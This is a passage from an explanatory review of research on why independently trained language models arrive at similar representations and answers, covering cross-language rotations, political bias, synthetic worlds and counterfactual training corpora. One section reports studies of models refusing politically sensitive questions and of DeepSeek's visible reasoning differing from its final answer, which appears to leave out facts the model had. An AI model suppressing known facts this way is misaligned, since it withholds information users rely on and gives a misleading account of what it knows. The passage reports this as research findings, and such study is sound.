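CKA measures how similar two arrangements are, but it doesn't provide a way to turn one into the other. For that, Zhou and colleagues used the Procrustes method, which finds the rotation or reflection W that brings one set of points as close as possible to another:

$$W^{\star}=\underset{W^{\top}W=I}{\arg\min}\;\lVert XW-Y\rVert^{2}$$

Each row of X is one model's representation of a sentence, and the same row of Y is the other model's representation of that sentence's translation. The condition WᵀW = I means that W preserves all distances and angles.

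Suppose an English model represents "The dog barks" as (1, 0) and "It is raining" as (0, 1), while a French model represents their translations as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise maps both English vectors to the French ones. If the English model represents a third sentence as (0.6, 0.8), the same turn predicts (−0.8, 0.6) for its French translation. Only the third sentence tests the turn, because the first two were used to fit it.

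Zhou and colleagues fitted each rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. The rotated sentence was closest to its own translation 88.7% of the time. Without rotation, the rate was 0.2%, about what chance would give. With rotation, the rate was 77.5% when the candidates also included the sentences used for fitting.

A more flexible linear map, which can stretch some directions more than others, brought sentences closer to their targets on average than a rotation did, but found the right translation less often (81.4% of the time). A small neural network did no better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a rotation works better because it preserves the angles used to find the nearest sentence.

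After rotation, the two models' representations are similar enough to pick out one sentence from a thousand, but they are still far from identical. In the four language pairs examined most closely, the remaining error at a middle layer was 79% to 93% as large as the target representations. Much of this error lay in directions that the target model hardly uses to distinguish sentences.

### Moving a fact between models

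Two models could arrange sentences the same way in their internal representations and still use those representations differently. Zhou and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations (its internal numbers) while it processes a sentence.

For each pair of facts, the English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers record its activations at the word "France". They rotate these activations with the map fitted earlier. The German model then reads the German version of "The capital of Italy is", and the researchers replace its activations at the word for Italy with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer up to the last. They do not retrain either model or refit the rotation.

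The 30 countries form 870 ordered pairs. In German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the replacement moved the answer towards the English model's fact in 66% to 85% of cases. Using the receiving model's own activation for France, which needs no rotation, gave a rate of 76% to 98%, which is the ceiling for any map between languages. Random activations with the same average and spread gave about 50%, and unrotated English activations gave less than that.

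The success measure is generous because it counts any case in which the German model gives a higher probability to the first piece of "Paris" than it did before the replacement. If the probability of "Rome" fell from 60% to 55% and that of "Paris" rose from 1% to 2%, the case would count as a success, although the model would still answer "Rome". Zhou and colleagues write that the replacement flips the prediction to the English model's answer in most cases, but their success rates show only that it makes that answer more likely.

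They also chose the starting layer separately for each language, to make both the ceiling and the rotated result as high as possible. This probably raised the figures a little. For German, the rotated result was 85% with the chosen layer and 79.7% in a second experiment that always started at layer 2. That experiment also tested other kinds of fact:

| Fact moved from English to German | Pairs | German model's own activation | Rotated English activation | Random activation |
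|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City's country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country's continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark's city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work's author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work's composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention's inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The rotated activation beat the random one for every kind of fact. Its lead over the German model's own activation in the last two rows is probably noise, since each row has only 56 pairs. For continents, random activations succeeded only 5% of the time, so a success rate of 53% is well above chance. Without the random control, a reader might assume a 50% baseline and mistake that result for chance.

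These results are stronger evidence than similarity scores because the German model uses what the English model learned about France. Landau and Keren recommended this kind of study, which examines what an internal state does.

### Does the match come from the world?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that alignment can emerge "from the structure of language and the world it describes". Language seems to matter a good deal in their data. Of the five measures they compared, the difference in grammar between two languages best predicted how similar the models were, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Models trained on English and German, which are closely related, had a CKA of 0.82, compared with 0.64 for models trained on Chinese and Arabic.

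If the world were the only cause, a difference in word order shouldn't matter. But the effect of grammar may partly reflect shared content, because languages with similar grammar are often spoken in neighbouring countries, whose writers share news, history and translated books. Zhou and colleagues note that their measures of language distance are correlated, and they don't try to separate them. Grammar also doesn't explain the whole match, since even Chinese and Arabic match far better than the shuffled baseline. Researchers can test this more cleanly with artificial languages, whose grammar and meaning they can vary separately.

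Using human translations also limits what the experiments can show. Translators try to give both sentences the same meaning and emphasis, so the similarity scores and the rotations come from sentences that match as closely as people can make them. The results show that the models can represent the same statement in a similar way, but agreement on an open question also depends on which statements each model has learned to make.

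Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 lines from each corpus and found that at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora were in English. That would be about a megabyte per gigabyte of text, less than the smallest amount they used to train any model, so English text in the other corpora is unlikely to explain the match. The corpora may also contain translated text, which this check would not detect because a language detector classifies a German translation of an English article as German.

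The Goldfish corpora contain some translated text. Chang and colleagues excluded languages for which they had only the Bible, but they kept Bible text for the others and included collections of translations such as Tatoeba. Tatoeba is one of the four sets of sentences that Zhou and colleagues used for testing, so the models may have seen some of those sentences in training. This can't explain the main result, because scores were slightly higher on FLORES, another of the four sets, which Chang and colleagues had removed from the training data. However, removing the test sentences doesn't remove the many other texts that have been translated between languages.

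The facts in the intervention are all true and mostly well known, so the world explanation and the shared-data explanation predict the same answers. A better test would use misconceptions that are common in one language and rare in another. Suppose most English texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia and almost all Japanese texts named Canberra. If the English model answered "Sydney" and the Japanese model "Canberra", each would be repeating the most common answer in its training texts. If both answered "Canberra", the English model would have learned the truth despite the error in most of its texts.

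The Goldfish models are probably too weak for this. On a reading test with four options per question, they averaged 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%. On a common-sense test with two options, they got 55.1%. Larger models can answer such questions, but most of them were trained on several languages.

### Answers from Chinese and American models

Comparisons of large models from different countries don't separate languages as cleanly as the Goldfish study does. Developers train most leading models, including Qwen2.5, on many languages. Even most larger models released as monolingual have measurable amounts of other languages in their training data, according to Zhou and colleagues.

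Even a small share of English in the training data can be a lot of text. If a Chinese developer trained a model on a trillion tokens and only 5% were English, that would be 50 billion tokens of English, about 250 times as much as the largest English Goldfish model was trained on. The studies below compare finished models, so the researchers couldn't vary the share of English or hold it fixed. Most of the comparisons concern politics, where developers and governments have the strongest reasons to influence the answers.

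In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on 3,991 political figures, using as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They first asked a model to describe a person, with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how positive or negative the writer seemed to be about that person. This avoids asking for opinions directly, because answers to direct questions often change with the wording of the question.

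The ratings varied with both the language of the question and the region of the developer. American models questioned in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models questioned in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But the two groups differ in the language of the question, the training text and the developer's tuning, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

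Asking one model the same question in two languages holds the developer and the weights fixed. Zhou and Zhang (2023) did this with GPT models in *Red AI?*. The answers in simplified Chinese tended to give more pro-China information than the English answers, and in each language the models were less critical of the problems of the country associated with that language. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers have since found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also give more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

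OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to tune their models to favour Beijing when answering in Chinese, so differences in the training text are a more likely cause. Chinese text reflects censorship, and a model trained on it may reproduce the resulting bias without its developer intending it.

An older experiment that varied the text but not the language supports this explanation. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. Classifiers built on each set of embeddings then labelled the sentiment of news headlines. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Baidu classifier labelled it negative and the Wikipedia classifier positive. Both encyclopedias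 describe the same Hong Kong, so the difference must come from what their writers could or chose to say.

### Text or tuning

Developers' tuning can produce the same pattern as a difference in training text. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused to answer far more often than models from elsewhere. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the 2026 study covered nine models and 145 politically sensitive questions, with refusal rates of 30% to 60% for Chinese models and 0% to 3% for Western ones. Pan and Xu also found that the differences shrank when questions were less sensitive, so model quality is unlikely to be the only cause.

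A refusal is weak evidence of what a model learned from its training text. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek, whose reasoning users can read before its final answer. The reasoning and the answer differed most on politically sensitive questions, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government. In such cases the model may have learned the relevant facts but left them out of the answer. A comparison of final answers would count this as a disagreement with American models, even if all the models had learned the same facts.

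The effects of tuning can also spread from one model to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 model and models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs, avoided politically charged questions in more than one language. Two models may therefore share an evasive answer even if they were first trained on different corpora.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official UN languages. It found refusals and omissions in every group, not only the Chinese models, and these mostly suited the developer's domestic audience.

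Even comparing one model's answers in two languages doesn't fully rule out tuning as a cause of differences, because a developer's restrictions can depend on the language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Milder restrictions of this kind could also affect the answers a model does give.

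On surveys about values, Chinese and American models are much more alike. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten models from each country and compared the answers with those of Chinese and American people. One questionnaire was 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. On both questionnaires, all the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

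On the World Values Survey, the models were more similar to American respondents than to Chinese respondents by an average of 0.30, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gap calculated from the fitted effects was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, so the developer's country made little difference. Asking in the respondents' language raised the similarity by only about 0.04, as did telling the model it was a citizen of their country. The other questionnaire is less informative because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people.

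No fact about the world makes the American view of divorce correct, so the world can't explain this agreement. It could come from large amounts of English in the Chinese models' training data, from training on the outputs of American models, or from American and Chinese developers using similar methods to turn a model into a polite assistant. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires developers to embed socialist values, but this evidently wasn't enough to make the models answer like Chinese respondents.

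To separate the effects of training text from those of tuning, researchers could test models before developers tune them as assistants. Pythia and Zh-Pythia would be a good pair to start with because they have the same architecture and size, but Pythia was trained on English text and Zh-Pythia on Chinese. Researchers could test both on facts that English and Chinese texts describe differently, and check what each training corpus contains about those facts.

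## Models trained on artificial worlds with known rules

Researchers know exactly what two corpora from an artificial world share because they wrote the rules behind both, whereas nobody knows exactly how much German and Japanese web text have in common. Researchers can also change how much the artificial corpora share one step at a time. They can calculate the best possible prediction for each word and check how close a model comes to it.

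### Sentences that grow from a tree

Doshi and colleagues generate sentences from a tree-shaped grammar. A symbol at the top splits into two symbols, each of those splits into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 words. Each level has 16 possible symbols. Each symbol has four rules, each giving a pair of symbols it can split into, and the generator picks one rule at random. No two symbols share a pair, so someone who knows the rules can work back from the words to the top of the tree. The grammar can produce about 17 billion different sentences.

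Two languages share the upper levels, which determine meaning, but have different symbols and rules at the lower ones. To make a pair of translations, the researchers generate the upper part of the tree once and then complete it separately in each language. They compared languages that share three, two or one of the four levels:

| Shared levels | Language-specific levels | Possible meanings | Ways to express each meaning in one language |
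|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 262,144 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,024 | about 17 million |
| 1 | 3 | 64 | about 268 million |

In the last row, a sentence and its translation have very little in common. They share one of only 64 meanings, and everything else about them is random.

### Predicting the next word

A much smaller grammar shows why a model that only predicts words would learn anything about the upper levels. Suppose every sentence has two words about the weather followed by two words about an activity. Three combinations are equally likely: wet weather with an indoor activity, dry weather with an indoor activity, and dry weather with an outdoor one. Each of the four symbols has two equally likely phrases:

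| Symbol | Phrases |
|---|---|
| wet | "heavy rain", "light rain" |
| dry | "light wind", "clear sky" |
| indoor | "play chess", "watch films" |
| outdoor | "play football", "go swimming" |

The model sees the phrases but never the symbols. The best way to predict the next word is an algorithm called belief propagation, which passes probabilities up the tree from the words read so far and then down to the next word. On the way up, each symbol b gets the weight

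$$u(b)=\sum_{b\to(a_1,a_2)}u(a_1)\,u(a_2)$$

where the sum covers all of b's rules. A word that the model has read gets a weight of 1, and the alternatives to it get 0. Words it hasn't read yet all get the same weight. On the way down, a symbol a that follows its neighbour a′ gets the weight

$$d(a)=\sum_{b\to(a',a)}d(b)\,u(a')$$

and the algorithm rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model has read only "light". Wet weather appears in one of the three combinations and dry weather in two, so their downward weights are 1/3 and 2/3. One phrase for each begins with "light", so the next word is "rain" with a probability of 1/3 and "wind" with a probability of 2/3. The same calculation gives the other predictions:

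| Words so far | Best prediction for the next word |
|---|---|
| light | rain 33%, wind 67% |
| light rain | play 50%, watch 50% |
| light wind | play 50%, watch 25%, go 25% |
| light rain play | chess 100% |
| light wind play | chess 50%, football 50% |

The last two rows show that the right prediction after "play" depends on the symbol for wet or dry weather, even though neither symbol appears in the text. A model could memorise all twelve sentences of this small grammar, but not 17 billion sentences.

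Suppose a second model learns from Spanish sentences with the same three combinations, such as "lluvia fina, jugar ajedrez". It also has to separate wet weather from dry. The word "lluvia" is enough to identify wet weather, whereas the English word "light" is not. At the end, the second model has to turn "indoor" into Spanish words. The two models' calculations therefore differ at the start and the end but match in between.

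Belief propagation on the four-level grammar takes seven steps, three up and four down. If a network's successive layers carry out these steps, the representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar in the middle layers.

### Similarity without shared coordinates

Doshi and colleagues trained a separate network on each language and compared how the two arrange 2,048 pairs of translations. Their main measure, information imbalance, takes each sentence's nearest neighbour in one network and looks up how that neighbour ranks by closeness in the other:

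$$\Delta=\frac{2}{N^{2}}\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_n$$

N is the number of sentence pairs and rₙ is the neighbour's rank for sentence n. Unrelated networks score about 1, and networks with the same arrangement score close to 0. An average rank of 205 among the 2,048 pairs would give 0.20.

The separately trained networks behaved as predicted. Their representations of translations were dissimilar near the input, most similar in the middle layers and dissimilar again near the output. The similarity in the middle layers was lower when the languages shared fewer levels. Counting mutual nearest neighbours gave the same pattern.

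Similarity also depended on the amount of training text. Networks learn this kind of grammar from the bottom up, so with little text they learn only the rules specific to their language. Once they have enough text to learn the shared levels, they become increasingly similar. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found that models of different natural languages became more alike as their training text grew.

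The main experiments used text in which each phrase had a 10% chance of coming from the other language. If that was also true for the separately trained networks, neither learned from one language alone. Doshi and colleagues repeated the comparison without mixing, which is the cleaner test. Those results better fitted a shortcut version of the algorithm, in which similarity peaks at the second-to-last layer. The shortcut works because every tree has the same shape, so a network can skip the downward steps and combine everything it has inferred in one final step. In grammars where a symbol can split into either two or three parts, as phrases in natural languages can, the peak was in the middle again. The location of the peak therefore depends on the grammar and the training text as well as on what the languages share.

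A network can arrange two languages similarly without using the same coordinates for both. To test for shared coordinates, Doshi and colleagues trained one network on both languages and fitted a linear readout that recovers a hidden symbol, such as "wet", from the network's activity on sentences in one language. They then applied the readout to the other language without refitting it. The readout worked only if the network had seen enough sentences that mixed the two languages. The amount of text needed was inversely proportional to the share of mixed phrases, so cutting that share from 10% to 1% would require ten times as much text. Without mixing, the network's representations of the two languages became similar but never aligned, however much text it received.

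This fits what Zhou and colleagues found with English and German models, whose representations matched only after a rotation. Separately trained models have no mixed sentences to align their coordinates, so the need for a rotation is expected and doesn't count against the world explanation.

### Seven tasks about one map

In the grammar experiments, both networks have the same task, predicting the next word of a sentence. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) kept the world fixed and varied the models' tasks. The world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with a random identification number. The models never saw the cities' coordinates. They learned from lines of text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities.

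The seven tasks were finding the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one city to another, the angle between three cities, the area of the triangle they form, and the perimeter of a larger shape, determining whether a city lies inside a shape, and determining whether two lines between cities cross. Park trained small transformers on one task each, then on several tasks together, with three seeds.

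A linear readout could recover the cities' coordinates from models trained on every task except line crossing, so those models represented the map in some form. But the representations differed greatly by task. Distance models arranged the cities along threads, angle models spread them over a surface, and compass models put them in separate clusters. CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and even models trained on the same task with different seeds varied considerably. A CKA of 0.48 is still well above the near-zero scores of models that failed to learn line crossing.

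Training on two tasks made the models much more alike. CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations and at least 0.89 between seeds with the same combination. Models became more alike even when they had no task in common, such as one trained on distances and triangle areas and another trained on perimeters and whether cities lie inside a shape.

These results bear on Huh and colleagues' first argument, that fewer representations work as a model has to handle more tasks. Geometry shows how this could happen. A model that only handles angles on a map doesn't need the map's scale, because doubling the map's size leaves the angles unchanged. If the map instead becomes twice as wide and half as tall, areas stay the same, so a model that only handles areas doesn't need the proportions. A model that handles both angles and areas needs the scale and the proportions.

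But the argument doesn't explain why the distance models were the least like the others. The distances between all the cities determine the entire map, apart from its orientation and whether it is a mirror image, so distance alone restricts the possible maps more than angle or area alone does. The information a task requires therefore doesn't fully determine how a model represents that information.

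The gains also levelled off. In the later layers, average CKA was about 0.85 whether models were trained on two tasks or three, with no sign of approaching 1. Models trained on two tasks also saw two million different examples instead of one million, so models trained on two million examples of a single task would be a useful control. Park calls the results partial evidence for the argument and notes that he tested only one architecture and one kind of data.

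All seven tasks are also about the same coordinates, but a web corpus includes many tasks that have little to do with how the world is arranged, such as completing a cliché.

Park then tested whether a model with a good map could learn about new places. He took a model trained on all seven tasks and continued its training on examples about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the examples were about angles, the model could also use the new cities in its other tasks, but when they were about distances, it could use the cities only for distances. Combining distances with another task often gave worse results than the other task alone, and the new cities ended up in the wrong place on the model's internal map. A model that saw the same cities from the start of training placed them as accurately as any others. So even models with very similar representations could disagree about a new fact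 if they learned it in different forms.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Park's models could answer their questions and also had a map, but a model can predict very well without learning the rule that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from their past ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for).

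Newton's law of gravitation generated all these orbits. It states that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance:

$$F\propto\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^{2}}$$

To find out whether the model had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the forces and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

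The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the formula for the force requires the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its positions. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its mass barely affects its orbit.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, avoided this problem with a simpler simulation in which mass plays no role. They also found a flaw in the original method. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token with random starting weights, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. After training, the model still had only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force.

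Liu and colleagues gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. Two are enough to apply Newton's law, because they determine the planet's velocity, and its distance from the sun determines its acceleration. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}-\Delta t^{2}\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^{3}}$$

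where M is the mass of the sun and G is the gravitational constant. With many past positions, a model can instead do what Johannes Kepler did before Newton, which is to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it. To find out which method the models used, Liu and colleagues measured how well a linear readout could recover the forces and the shape of the ellipse from their internal activity:

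| Past positions available | R² for the forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Models given two positions represented the forces more accurately, and models given 100 represented the ellipse more accurately. The models given 100 positions also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

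The world and its law were the same throughout, so the difference came from the method. The Newtonian and Keplerian descriptions are both correct for these orbits. Models that learned them would give nearly the same answers about a single planet, but could disagree when a second planet pulls the first one off its ellipse. Likewise, two language models that agree on familiar questions may disagree on unfamiliar ones, even if everything they learned was true.

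### Board games

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place pieces and flip their opponent's. They trained models on lists of moves, without showing them the board. The models' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time. When the researchers then trained one model to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. In other tests, models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. The models had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move, so two models could predict the same move even if they represented the board differently.

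*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) examined the internals of a single model that learned two versions of the game, so its results don't measure agreement between models. One version scrambled the tokens that stand for the squares but kept the rules. The directions that represented the board in the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no more than chance. After the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions also rotated for the best alignment.

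When the two games had different rules, the model represented most of the board the same way for both. The representations differed mainly on squares where the rules would lead to different pieces. If one game was very unlikely given the moves so far, the model largely stopped tracking that game's board, even though the moves were still legal in it. A language model that learns from conflicting accounts of an event might similarly keep only the more common account, but Chawla and colleagues tested only a small model trained on equal mixtures of two games.

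### Shared structure by design

Doshi and colleagues gave their two languages the same rules, and Park based all his tasks on one map. These experiments show that shared structure can make models similar even when they have no documents or tasks in common. They don't show that this is why Claude and GPT agree, because the researchers built the structure in and didn't test whether natural text has one or how much of the agreement it explains.

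There is some evidence that real models work in a similar way. The theory of Doshi and colleagues implies that each layer adds more abstract information to what it carries over from the layer before. If so, removing the part of a layer's representation that the previous layer could predict should make the representations of a sentence and its translation more similar. They tested this with two open language models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on English sentences and their Romanian and Polish translations, and similarity increased in most layers. But the same model read both languages, so this evidence about how one model handles translations doesn't explain why separate models agree.

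Even if natural languages share their upper levels, those levels could describe either the world or the habits of its writers. The small weather grammar produces no sentences about people doing things outdoors in the rain. That could be because nobody in its world does, or because English and Spanish writers both leave it out. Either way, the sentences would be the same, and so would the two models trained on them.

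## Changing the training corpus to see whether answers follow it

Researchers can alter a training set so that its text differs from the facts, creating a counterfactual corpus. They train one model on this corpus and another on the original, then compare their answers. If the answers follow the change, the text determined them, but if they stay the same, something else in the corpus must support them.

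The informative experiments use corpora that contain both the truth and a falsehood. Replacing the truth everywhere tells us little. Suppose a statute gives fifteen days to appeal, and researchers change the figure to ten in every document in a corpus. A model trained on this corpus will answer "ten" because the correct figure is missing from its training data.

### Problems with a right and a wrong solution

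Krestnikov did this with 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x correctly simplifies to 2x + 15, while a solution with a random error might end in 2x + 11. When the errors follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer is 2x + 5, and every similar problem goes wrong in the same way.

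The main measure is the share of probability that a model gives to the correct solution:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have written for the problem, which is 12 on average for random errors.

Most earlier studies compared the correct solution with a single wrong one, which can be misleading. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions contain an error, but not which error belongs to which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly among the possible errors, so with 12 errors each wrong solution gets about 0.04. The correct solution is more probable in every comparison, although the model only reproduces the frequencies in its training text. When all 12 errors are counted, the correct solution's share of the probability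 is exactly 50%.

| Model size (weights) | Random errors: correct solution wins the comparison | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The comparisons alone suggest that every model strongly prefers correct solutions to random errors. The share shows a much weaker preference, and only in the largest model.

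The small models' low shares don't mean that they prefer errors, because small models also give some probability to wrong solutions that never occur in the corpus. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the smallest model had a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. A weak preference for the truth could therefore go unnoticed in the small models. In a second kind of corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference was already visible at 12 million weights and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

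Models of every size failed to prefer the truth over a single false rule. They favored the true solution in slightly under 50% of cases because the false solutions are about half a character shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get more probability. When the solutions were the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

When the false rule became more common than the correct one, the models followed it. The smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of cases when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Random errors were less harmful. With four random errors for every correct solution, the largest model's share of correct solutions was still 36%, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies.

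### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov then tested whether it matters how predictable an error is. In these corpora, a wrong answer to a multiplication is the right answer plus an offset from a table of ten. One digit of the problem determines which offset applies. If the table gives 3 for the digit 7, for example, 17 × 4 becomes 71 instead of 68. A model can learn this pattern and apply it to new problems. The table below shows the correct answer's share on problems that were not in the training text:

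| Wrong answers in the corpus | 418 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 99.0% |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, a rule that is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. So the correct answer lost its advantage as the errors became easier to predict.

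The shares below 50% are harder to interpret. The models may have moved towards the false answers, or they may just have been less sure of the right one. In a model with 474 million weights, the correct answer still got 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern predicts. The corpora also contained different sets of problems, so some may have been harder than others.

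Krestnikov reports one exception, in which the correct solution did win over a consistent error. The error always added the same number to the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution had a share of 55.6% in the largest model tested and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

Another result suggests that models may reject a falsehood more easily when it conflicts with other text. When the corpus also contained tasks that checked the results of a false rule against another area of mathematics, the smallest models preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2% without those tasks. But Krestnikov didn't measure the share in this test, so the rise could be misleading.

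The study is a preprint by a single author, and its current version withdraws the first version's main argument, that models filter out errors they can't predict. In the experiment behind that argument, the corpus contained several false rules and used one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate in comparisons with a wrong one from 47% to 79%, which looked like strong evidence of filtering. But the correct solution's share of the probability hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had split the wrong solutions' probability in two, so each was easier to beat.

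Krestnikov also altered 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One version replaced each name consistently, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of new paragraphs, so they didn't filter out the consistent change. This is a weaker test of truth than the mathematics, because an altered sentence can still be correct, as when "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". When each name changed at random instead, models preferred the original in about 70% of comparisons, but a model that only copied frequencies would prefer it in nearly all of them.

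### Why scattered errors matter less

Models can agree on the correct answer without any tendency to favor the truth, simply because it is the most common answer in their training text. Suppose 40% of the documents about the appeal deadline give the correct fifteen days, and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong numbers, so that each appears in 5% of documents. Models that learn these frequencies and give their most probable answer will all answer "fifteen". If the 60% all give ten days instead, they will all answer "ten".

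The shared-data explanation can therefore also account for much of the agreement on true answers. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so writers' independent mistakes tend to be spread too thinly to outweigh the right answer.

Krestnikov's results fit this. When the models wrote out their own solutions, the largest ones solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on one false rule. The models with 12 million weights, for which the share shows no preference for the truth, solved 46.7% and 31.7%.

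A common misconception resembles the false rule more than the random errors, because many writers repeat it in the same form. If most text about lesser-known scripts links them to religion, as Fukui suggests, models from any developer could learn that link as easily as a fact. But Krestnikov's models are far smaller than commercial ones, and mathematics with invented errors is much simpler than web text. The results show that training on text doesn't reliably remove a consistent falsehood, but they don't measure how many such falsehoods survive in Claude or GPT.

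### Removing and adding documents

Models answer questions about a fact better when the names in it appear together in more training documents. Most of the evidence for this came from finished models, so it could not show that the documents were the cause. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues removed every document in which the names from a set of factual questions appeared together, which was 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

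Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, offer a cheaper method that repeats only a short stretch of training. It has three steps:

1. Choose questions that a model first learned to answer at a particular point in training.
2. Find the documents just before that point that seem relevant to those questions.
3. Replace these documents with unrelated ones, then repeat that stretch of training from the same starting weights.

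To add documents instead, the researchers moved relevant ones from later in training to an earlier stretch. They used two open models, the 1-billion- and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, and changed stretches of 500 and 150 training steps.

The first experiment used simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. These were 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in that stretch of the training data. Replacing every document that contained either name stopped the models from learning the facts, but these were 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

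The second experiment used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. A keyword search selected up to 1,000 documents per question to remove or add:

| Test | Model size | Accuracy before removal | After removal | Accuracy before addition | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
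| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The "before" figures come from repeating the same stretch of training on unchanged text. The addition figures are below the 25% expected from guessing because the researchers chose questions the model hadn't learned yet.

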